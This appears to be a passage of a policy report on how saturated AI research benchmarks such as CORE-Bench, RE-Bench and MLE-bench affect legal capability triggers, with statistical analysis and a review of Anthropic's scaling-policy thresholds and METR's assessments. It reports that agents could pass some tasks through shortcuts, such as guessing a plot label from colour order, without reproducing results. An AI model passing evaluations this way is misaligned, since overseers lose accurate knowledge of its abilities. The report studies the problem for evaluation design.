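- In seven, the grading was too strict or failed to allow for a second correct answer. One agent, for example, gave an unrounded number where the answer key had a rounded one.
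- Four were unsolvable, because data or software had disappeared or because the results changed from run to run.
- Three had faulty or unclear questions.
- One had the wrong answer in the key. The question asked for the highest value on an axis, and the key gave the lowest.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that 20 tasks had shortcuts, which let an agent get the right answer without reproducing the result. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Another could be answered by counting rows in a data file. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had errors or shortcuts, including four that had both.

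Errors make agents look worse than they are, while shortcuts make them look better. These effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is poor evidence that the individual tasks are sound.

Such faults are hard to find while agents are weak. In 2024 agents often got stuck installing software before they could take a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grading would reject. One task had given the same answer in all three of the original test runs. After several strong agents failed it for no visible reason, two more runs showed that the answer varied. A government that adopts a suite while agents still fail most of it will probably adopt undiscovered faults with it. It would then have to correct the answer key just as scores approached the threshold, when companies would have the most reason to dispute every change.

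Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, which left 39 in the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The top scores remained very high. Opus 4.6 passed every task with CORE-Agent, and several set-ups with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 passed 38 (97.4%). The shortcuts therefore don't explain why the original test saturated.

The team also tested whether agents could do the same work in other fields, using a separate suite of 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agent set-ups scored between 84% and 100%, and the top five were too close to separate statistically. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new disciplines, although the selection of tasks may have raised scores slightly. In the last round of checks, the team examined tasks that agents had failed and removed five as faulty. Even if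 each removal was justified, checking only failed tasks for faults tends to raise scores.

### Papers whose code may not run

The code for the original CORE-Bench papers was also already known to work, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises as a clear selection bias. Siegel and colleagues had defended the choice by saying that they were measuring whether agents can run code, which doesn't require papers whose code fails. They had also kept only programs that finish within 45 minutes. These choices make grading practical, but they remove some of the difficulty that researchers face. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analysed, people fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

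Agents have done much worse on papers chosen without this filter. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one preselected result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Where the authors had released code, data and a trained model, the best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the results. Its success rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself, and to 12% when it also had no code. Another model reached 15% without code.

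None of the four models tested was a leading laboratory's flagship, so weaker models must account for some of the gap between 41% and CORE-Bench's 97%. The drop from 41% to 12% is more informative because the model and scaffold stayed the same, though the papers differed. It suggests that saturating a test of rerunning code is weak evidence that an agent can rebuild an experiment from its description.

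Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget, so lack of computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For a rough human comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

### The same model at 51% and 95%

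On the corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. One scaffold was the coding agent made by the model's developer (Codex CLI for OpenAI's model and Claude Code for Anthropic's).

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |

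The amount of reasoning allowed varied between some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 had the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI. It passed 20 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex CLI. A longer time limit for CORE-Agent would probably not have eliminated the difference, since it allowed five hours per task and Codex CLI allowed 45 minutes.

The logs indicate that the agents worked differently. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure 56% of the time with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. Across all the models, agents that turned to images after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time. Agents also succeeded more often when they repaired the specific fault in a program (95%) than when they rewrote the program from scratch (68%), and they made far fewer direct repairs with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI.

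Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern and did best with CORE-Agent. Whether a law required one standard scaffold or the developer's own, the tests would therefore underestimate some models. Naming the scaffold product may not be enough, because a routine software update could move a model across a threshold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

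Set-ups with equal scores can also pass different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If a task counts as passed when any of the three scaffolds succeeds, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both reach 100%. For a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, this combined score is probably more accurate than any single result, although some of the gain comes from having three attempts.

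### The case against "retire and replace"

When a test saturates, researchers usually retire it and release a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire and replace" and argue that it means treating accuracy as the only thing worth measuring. Even after the leading agents all pass, researchers can use the same tasks to measure how consistently the agents pass, how much they cost to run and how much they help people. A harder replacement also starts with undiscovered faults, while an old suite has had years of correction.

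This argument doesn't justify keeping a trigger that depends on a 90% pass rate, because every leading model will set it off. It is stronger when a government wants to track change, since cost, for example, can keep falling after accuracy has stopped rising. GPT-5.3-Codex and one set-up of GPT-5.4 both passed 97.4% of the corrected tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. On the Princeton leaderboard, Opus 4.1 cost $412 to run on the whole test and passed 51%. Opus 4.5, released about three months later, cost $87 with Claude Code and passed 78% before the corrections. Falling costs matter for AI research because they let a company afford to run more agents at once. A regulator would need to record how much text the models process as well as the cost, since a developer can change its prices without changing its model.

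To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents on the suite five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, so consistency will probably approach its ceiling soon after accuracy does. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent that can't tell which of its results to trust still needs someone to check them, and this weakness isn't visible from the pass rate alone.

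The last measure was a randomised trial in which five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in social science, with a limit of three hours per session. They worked with an agent running GPT-5.4 in 25 sessions and without AI in 25. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. The agent did everything after the initial set-up on its own in 19 of its 25 sessions, so most of the time saved came from automation rather than from people and AI working together. In the other six, people helped mainly with installing software, running code and working out why results differed.

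AI may have saved more time on these papers than the trial measured, because five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. However, the five evaluators also co-wrote the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have influenced how quickly they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had unusually good documentation. The trial measured speed rather than correctness, because the team had no independently verified results to compare with the published ones.

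## What a score near the ceiling can still tell

When scores are close to 100%, one or two tasks can decide whether a trigger fires. In the hypothetical law with 40 tasks, a developer must notify the government once its model passes 36 of them, or 90%. Legislators who adopt such a rule presumably want to know how well the model does this kind of work in general, and the 40 tasks are only a sample of it. On another sample of equal difficulty, the same model might pass 34 or 38.

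### How precisely a score of 90% can be read

A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a score. For a model that passes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Setting $z$ to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which means intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 36 passes out of 40, the centre is 86.5% and the margin is 9.5 points, so the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The score can't show whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, a model with 36 passes has a 39% chance of a true rate of 90% or more.

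Many evaluators use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which gives 81% to 99% here. It is unreliable near the ceiling. If a model passes all 40 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 40 tasks can't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such formulas on 80,000 simulated test results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and name MLE-bench, which has 75 competitions, as a small test.

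Every result from 33 to 39 passes has a Wilson interval that includes 90%. The corrected CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, has the same problem. Nadgir and colleagues report Wilson intervals for 20 combinations of model and scaffold. The intervals for 18 of these combinations include 90%, even though their scores range from 82% to 97%. Only the perfect score has an interval entirely above 90%, and it starts at 91.0%.

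A law can settle in advance who bears this uncertainty. A model has to pass all 40 tasks if the duty begins only when the whole interval is above 90%, but 33 passes are enough if it begins as soon as the top of the interval reaches 90%. The choice between these rules moves the effective threshold by seven tasks, more than most disputes over whether to set it at 85% or 90% would.

More tasks would narrow the interval, but a model that scores 95% needs about 140 tasks before its whole interval is above 90%. One human attempt cost Jaffe and Sherburn $9,123, so two human attempts at each of 100 extra tasks would cost about $1.8 million. Running the model again on the same tasks is much cheaper. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs, reported as an average with its standard error. Repeated runs show how much the score varies by chance, but not how much it depends on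 the choice of competitions.

The intervals also assume that the results are independent. If ten of the 40 tasks use the same dataset, a model that can't load it will probably fail all ten. Bowyer and colleagues found that the simple formula was unreliable for such grouped questions, even with the usual correction. A 97% pass rate on RE-Bench is therefore less certain than it would be if it came from 39 separate tasks, because it comes from many runs on a handful of environments.

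### Why easy tasks carry little information

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, explains why scores become less useful as models improve. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task on one scale. In the simplest version, a model of ability $\theta$ passes a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. A model one logit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model three logits above it passes 95% of the time.

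The information that one result adds to the estimate of ability is $P(1-P)$. For a task matched to the model, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. For a task that is three logits too easy, it is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, because an evaluator learns little from a pass that was almost certain. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Forty matched tasks provide 10 units of information and a standard error of 0.32 logits, while forty tasks three logits too easy provide 1.8 units and a standard error of 0.74. It would take about 220 of the easy tasks to reach the precision of the 40 matched ones.

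The table applies this to the four successive models from the earlier example. For simplicity, all 40 tasks have the same difficulty, set to zero.

| Passes | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Estimated ability (logits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 55% | 40–69% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 77.5% | 62–88% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 37 | 92.5% | 80–97% | 2.51 | 0.60 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 87–99.6% | 3.66 | 1.01 |

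Although each gain in score is smaller than the last, the gains in logits are 1.04, 1.28 and 1.15, so progress has been roughly steady. But the last gain has a standard error of about 1.2 logits, so the fourth model could be no better than the third, or the improvement could have been twice as large as the one before. A fifth model that passed all 40 tasks would have no finite ability estimate, because a higher estimate would always make a perfect score more likely. Evaluators can get a finite estimate by adding an assumption about which abilities are likely, but the result then depends heavily on that assumption.

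Real suites contain tasks of varying difficulty, so evaluators can concentrate on those that are still informative. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted item response theory (IRT) models to the results of 102 language models, then chose each new question based on the tested model's earlier answers. They tested this method on successive training versions of six models, which should normally keep improving. With 50 questions per benchmark, the correlation between the order of the versions and their estimated ability was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for an earlier way of choosing questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to safety benchmarks. In tests of 192 models, they found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace each of several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of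 the cost.

Careful selection helps only if the suite still contains tasks that are hard enough. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the share of questions with almost no information is largest for the weakest and strongest models. Estimates of which questions are informative were also unstable for these models. For fairly strong models, two reasonable ways of calculating information, one of which allowed for uncertainty about difficulty, tended to rank the questions in opposite orders. The problem is worse for research suites, which have few tasks and few tested models. If every model passes a task, evaluators can't tell how easy it is.

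### Firing too early and going silent afterwards

A trigger can fire long before the danger arrives if its tasks are too easy. In the table, a 90% score corresponds to an ability of about 2.2 logits, so the third model sets off the trigger. Suppose a model needs an ability of 5 to automate AI research. If progress continues at the same pace, the fifth model will be at about 4.8 and the sixth at about 6.0, so the first notice arrives three models early. The test may have measured the third model's ability quite accurately, but the legislature attached the duty to the wrong level of ability.

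Raising the threshold would not fix the law. On these tasks, an ability of 5 corresponds to an expected score of 99.3%, so the closest threshold the law could set is a perfect score. But a model with a 97.5% chance of passing each task, whose ability is well below 5, will get a perfect score 36% of the time. Only harder tasks can reliably distinguish the two levels of ability.

The other failure is that a trigger provides no information about what happens after it fires, even if the legislature chose exactly the right level. On average, the fifth model would pass 39.7 tasks and the sixth 39.9. A government that wants to tell them apart needs a second trigger with harder tasks, ready before the first one fires. If instead the only problem is that the trigger fires too early, the legislature can keep it as a first-stage warning and add a later stage.

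### False alarms, misses and lead time

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires for a system below the level of concern, and a miss when it fails to fire for a system above that level. Suppose the level of concern is a true success rate of 90%. A model with a true rate of 85% will, by luck, pass at least 36 of the 40 tasks 26% of the time. If five companies each test one such model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%. A model with a true rate of 95% will pass fewer than 36 tasks 5% of the time.

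Faulty tasks can make misses far more common. If four of the 40 tasks are impossible, as four of the 45 in CORE-Bench were, a model has to pass all of the other 36 to reach the 90% threshold. A model that passes each of those 95% of the time will reach the threshold in only 16% of tests.

A saturated trigger misses hardly any models above the level of concern, because it flags nearly every model. If two of ten leading models were above that level, a saturated test would flag all ten, and the government would have to audit them all. A harder test that flagged those two and only two of the other eight would cut the number of audits to four.

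Lead time is the period between the trigger firing and the arrival of the first dangerous system. A lower threshold usually gives more lead time but also more false alarms. How much lead time a government needs depends on its planned response. Sending a letter takes days, but hiring auditors or securing a company's computers could take many months.

Unlike most other evidence here, benchmarks can show an ability before companies use it widely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking defects in AI-assisted research and how long people take to find them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that these are lagging indicators, because the harm comes first. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and the use of agents, but neither has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

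A government could combine the two kinds of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends early indicators that include the number and length of experiments that agents run and the kinds of research problem that companies delegate to them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also suggests tracking the pace of progress directly, for example through improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Unlike benchmark scores, these measures do not reach a maximum when models pass every task. However, most of the data exists only inside the companies, while anyone with enough computing power can run a public benchmark.

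### What 60 benchmarks show about saturation

The broadest evidence on how often benchmarks lose their power to distinguish models is the study by Akhtar and colleagues. A team of 23 researchers recorded the features of 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them chosen because leading developers often report them or other researchers often cite them. For each benchmark, they compared the scores of the best model, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the amount of difference that chance could produce:

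$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. The index $S$ is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation (at least 0.7), 14 were at 0.9 or above.

The exact count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 40-task suite is therefore treated as having about six tasks. If the best model scored 97.5% and the fifth-best 90%, the index would be 0.73, or high saturation. With all 40 tasks counted, it would be 0.14, or low. When the team counted all questions in its own data, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to another of its five saturation categories, usually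 a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have done so.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. A benchmark on which five models all score 30% would count as highly saturated, although under the team's written definition this would be stagnation. A regulator who used the index to decide when to retire a test would have to check the scores as well.

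A benchmark's age alone was only weakly related to saturation, but when the team analysed many features together, age and the number of questions predicted it most consistently. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Citations made no clear difference once the team allowed for age. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference either, though only four benchmarks did this.

Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging for research suites, but the evidence is weak because the study was observational and the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Specialists built both RE-Bench and CORE-Bench, but agents still came close to the top of each within 15 months.

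### A model of how a test wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as equipment that loses value with use. In their model, a system's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus two kinds of error:

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here $\xi$ is systematic error, such as a gain from training on the answers, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the validity of the benchmark. As $B$ falls, the noise grows and the same score gives less information about quality.

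Validity is the weighted sum of what each task contributes. A task contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and less if developers have seen it or trained for it. As models improve, the easy tasks stop contributing, and the remaining signal comes from a shrinking group of hard ones. Esposito and Zhang do not specify exactly how contribution depends on difficulty, but IRT's $P(1-P)$ has the shape they describe. Using that formula, with equal weights and no leaked tasks, the validity of the 40-task suite falls from 10 when the tasks match the models' ability to 1.8 when they are three logits too easy.

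The two approaches give different estimates of how much this matters. In IRT, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so it rises by a factor of 2.4. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, the noise is inversely proportional to validity and rises by a factor of 5.5. They chose their formula for simplicity and didn't estimate it from test results, so it supports the claim that a fixed test gets worse but doesn't support a forecast of how fast.

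Their model also includes maintenance. Validity next year equals this year's validity, minus depreciation, plus whatever new tasks add:

$$B_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)B_t + A$$

If a test's validity starts at 10 and halves each year ($\delta = 0.5$), its owners have to add 5 units a year to keep it at 10. Without new tasks, validity falls to 2.5 in two years. Esposito and Zhang argue that upkeep becomes steadily more expensive because only a few experts can write tasks that the best models fail. Private producers will spend too little on upkeep, since most of the benefit goes to regulators and the public.

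Their evidence for rising costs is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult work costs more, but the professionals weren't necessarily writing benchmarks, and the data don't show how costs change as models improve. The argument that private spending is too low doesn't depend on these figures and seems stronger, because a company whose product has just passed a test has little reason to pay for a harder one.

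### What the logs of passed tasks add

Evaluators can still learn from a saturated suite by reading how models solved its tasks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this on past models. They grouped models by half-year and called a task saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all passed it. They then tried to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder tasks, using only logs of saturated tasks that the models had solved.

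The best method had a language model compare two logs and judge which came from the more capable model. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline prediction that ignored the logs. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units on the ability scale instead of 1.2. The method worked best on coding, where its average squared error was 0.14, compared with 2.14 for the baseline. It also beat the baseline on coding for six commercial models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge couldn't see their reasoning.

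However, the method failed badly on a new type of model. In early 2025, judges familiar only with older models underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in the study by two to three units. The error remained large even after the researchers removed the reasoning from the logs. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because a new type of model might cause a sudden jump in research ability. Comparing logs could help a government decide which of several similar models to audit first, but a low estimate shouldn't reassure anyone about an unfamiliar type of model.

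### When fixed triggers would have fired

The history of the four research suites can show how fixed triggers would have performed. The dates below are this report's own calculations from published scores, not results reported by the suites' developers. Each row shows what would have happened if a government had adopted the rule when the suite came out and never changed it.

| Suite and launch | Rule | Would have fired | Months after launch |
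|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, Nov 2024 | Agents outscore experts when both have 2 hours | Nov 2024 | 0 |
| RE-Bench, Nov 2024 | 90% of runs reach METR's pass mark | Feb 2026 | 15 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Sept 2024 | 90% of tasks, grading corrected by hand | Dec 2025 | 15 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Sept 2024 | 90% of tasks, automatic grading | Not by Dec 2025 | – |
| MLE-bench, Oct 2024 | Medals in 50% of attempts | Dec 2025 | 14 |
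| MLE-bench, Oct 2024 | Medals in 90% of attempts | Not by Nov 2026 | – |
| PaperBench Code-Dev, April 2025 | 90% | Aug 2026 | 16 |
| PaperBench, full test, April 2025 | 90% | Unknown, as developers later reported reduced versions | – |

Some of these rules benefit from hindsight. METR set the RE-Bench pass mark only after launch, and nobody in October 2024 had a particular reason to choose 50% over 90% for MLE-bench. A trigger set at 50% fired after 14 months, while one set at 90% had not fired after 25.

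The dates also depend on which record the government consults. The Princeton team's leaderboard page for *Claude Code* lists the uncorrected CORE-Bench score, so an official who checked only that page would have concluded the trigger had not fired. For MLE-bench, OpenAI's leaderboard dates the first result above 50% to 7 December 2025, while Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)*, a page that collects results, dates it to 29 January 2026.

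In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The speed-up may have begun later than October 2025, which is just the end of METR's comparison period. Still, three of the triggers would have fired between December 2025 and February 2026, near the beginning of the faster period and nine to eleven months before METR published its estimate. The two-hour RE-Bench rule would have fired about a year too early, and PaperBench Code-Dev well after the faster period had begun.

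The three well-timed alarms are some evidence that fixed triggers can work once. They count as one episode rather than three independent successes, because models released within about three months of each other set off all three, and one episode can't show whether the timing was more than luck. The alarms would also have given little or no warning before the speed-up. They would have given no further warning between March and August 2026, while AI systems were taking over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. The only new alarm in those months would have been PaperBench Code-Dev's, in August.

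## How company triggers changed when their tests stopped discriminating

Leading AI companies have had their own capability triggers since 2023, and some have had to maintain them after the underlying tests saturated. Anthropic has the longest record. It published the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Over that period, the company moved from task scores to a staff survey, and then to a threshold on how fast AI is improving.

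### From task scores to a survey

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic measured autonomy partly by whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Even this simple rule was awkward to apply. In an October 2024 account of the policy's first year, included in its changelog for the policy (2026), the company said it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with better ones, although one reading of the text would have required it to amend the policy first. Some tests had also left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as giving it several attempts. The policy called for a sixfold safety margin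 in the scale of models, but Anthropic could not predict such a margin with confidence and relied on rough estimates. A government agency would find this harder, because it could not simply replace a task named in a statute.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently models use it. Short tasks could help rule out the lower threshold but could not show that a model had reached it. By November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, all the company's AI research tests were close to saturation.

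In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle a test that could no longer rule anything out, because the extra scrutiny did not require proof that the model needed it.

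The decision about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

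Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found no sign of strong pressure on these staff, but warned that questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results. The survey's wording could also have biased them, because it opened by telling staff that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and included a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, which had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubted that people can judge such things accurately.

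METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied mostly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. A survey about replacing whole researchers would miss the possibility that AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

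METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%, all of which would be easy changes to make. But if a survey were used as a legal trigger, the respondents would still have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company whose duties would depend on their answers, and many of them own part of it.

### A threshold with no named test

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two alternative conditions for reaching the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, with automation as a plausible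 and substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it would instead grow by $g^2$. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so $g$ is 9 and doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. Companies can't easily speed up the supply of chips. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is 3³, or three years of algorithmic progress in one.

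An earlier wording, from February, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would have been a much lower threshold. Anthropic clarified the text in April and described the change as minor, since it had always meant overall progress. If the wording had been in a law, the same ambiguity could have moved the trigger by many months.

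A threshold of this kind names no test suite, so it stays usable after models pass a particular one. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be used to determine whether a threshold has been passed. A legislature that copied the wording would therefore leave the choice of measurement to whoever applied the rule, probably the company.

The consequence of reaching the trigger has also become weaker. Anthropic plans stronger security research, closer logging of its AI development and risk reports with outside review. It recommends much stricter protections for the whole industry but no longer promises to meet them alone, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. The new trigger can remain in use after any one test suite saturates, but it has no fixed test and no longer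 requires an unconditional pause.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Within weeks of the threshold change, Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included the updated threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

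METR read a more detailed private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was an acceleration of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

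METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The estimate of 1.97 is below two but indistinguishable from it given the uncertainty, so either view of whether the models had crossed the threshold is defensible. A rule that starts a duty at exactly two has to specify whether to account for that uncertainty, just as the 40-task law does for a score of 36.

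### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt so far to measure research acceleration at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

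METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one growth rate to the models before October 2025 and another to those after it. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to spread task difficulty. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

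The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. So the published index data alone would not have shown that progress had doubled, but they suggest that it had sped up, since every version of the analysis gave a figure above one.

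The choice of baseline could change the result as much as the choice of statistical method. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period before AI made much difference. If that period was, say, 20% faster than METR's baseline, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. METR's baseline could also make the estimate too low, because programmers were already using AI in 2025 and some of the baseline's progress may have come from it.

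Saturation can also make the rate of progress uncertain. An index has no maximum, but its benchmarks do, and a new model that passes nearly every task is hard to place on the index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed increasing saturation in Anthropic's benchmarks among its caveats. A trigger based on the rate of progress therefore still needs someone to keep writing harder tasks.

### What outsiders could not see

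Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose where redactions mattered. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

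A regulator that relied on public models would probably have missed much of the acceleration. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's index. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months of extra progress, but Opus 4.7 was back within the trend's margin of error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the public models were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much less likely. METR dated each unreleased model from when most employees could use it, because a model can speed up research for months without ever going on sale.

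METR had limited access. It neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. None of this gives much reason to think the main finding is wrong, but a law could not depend on access that a company can withdraw.

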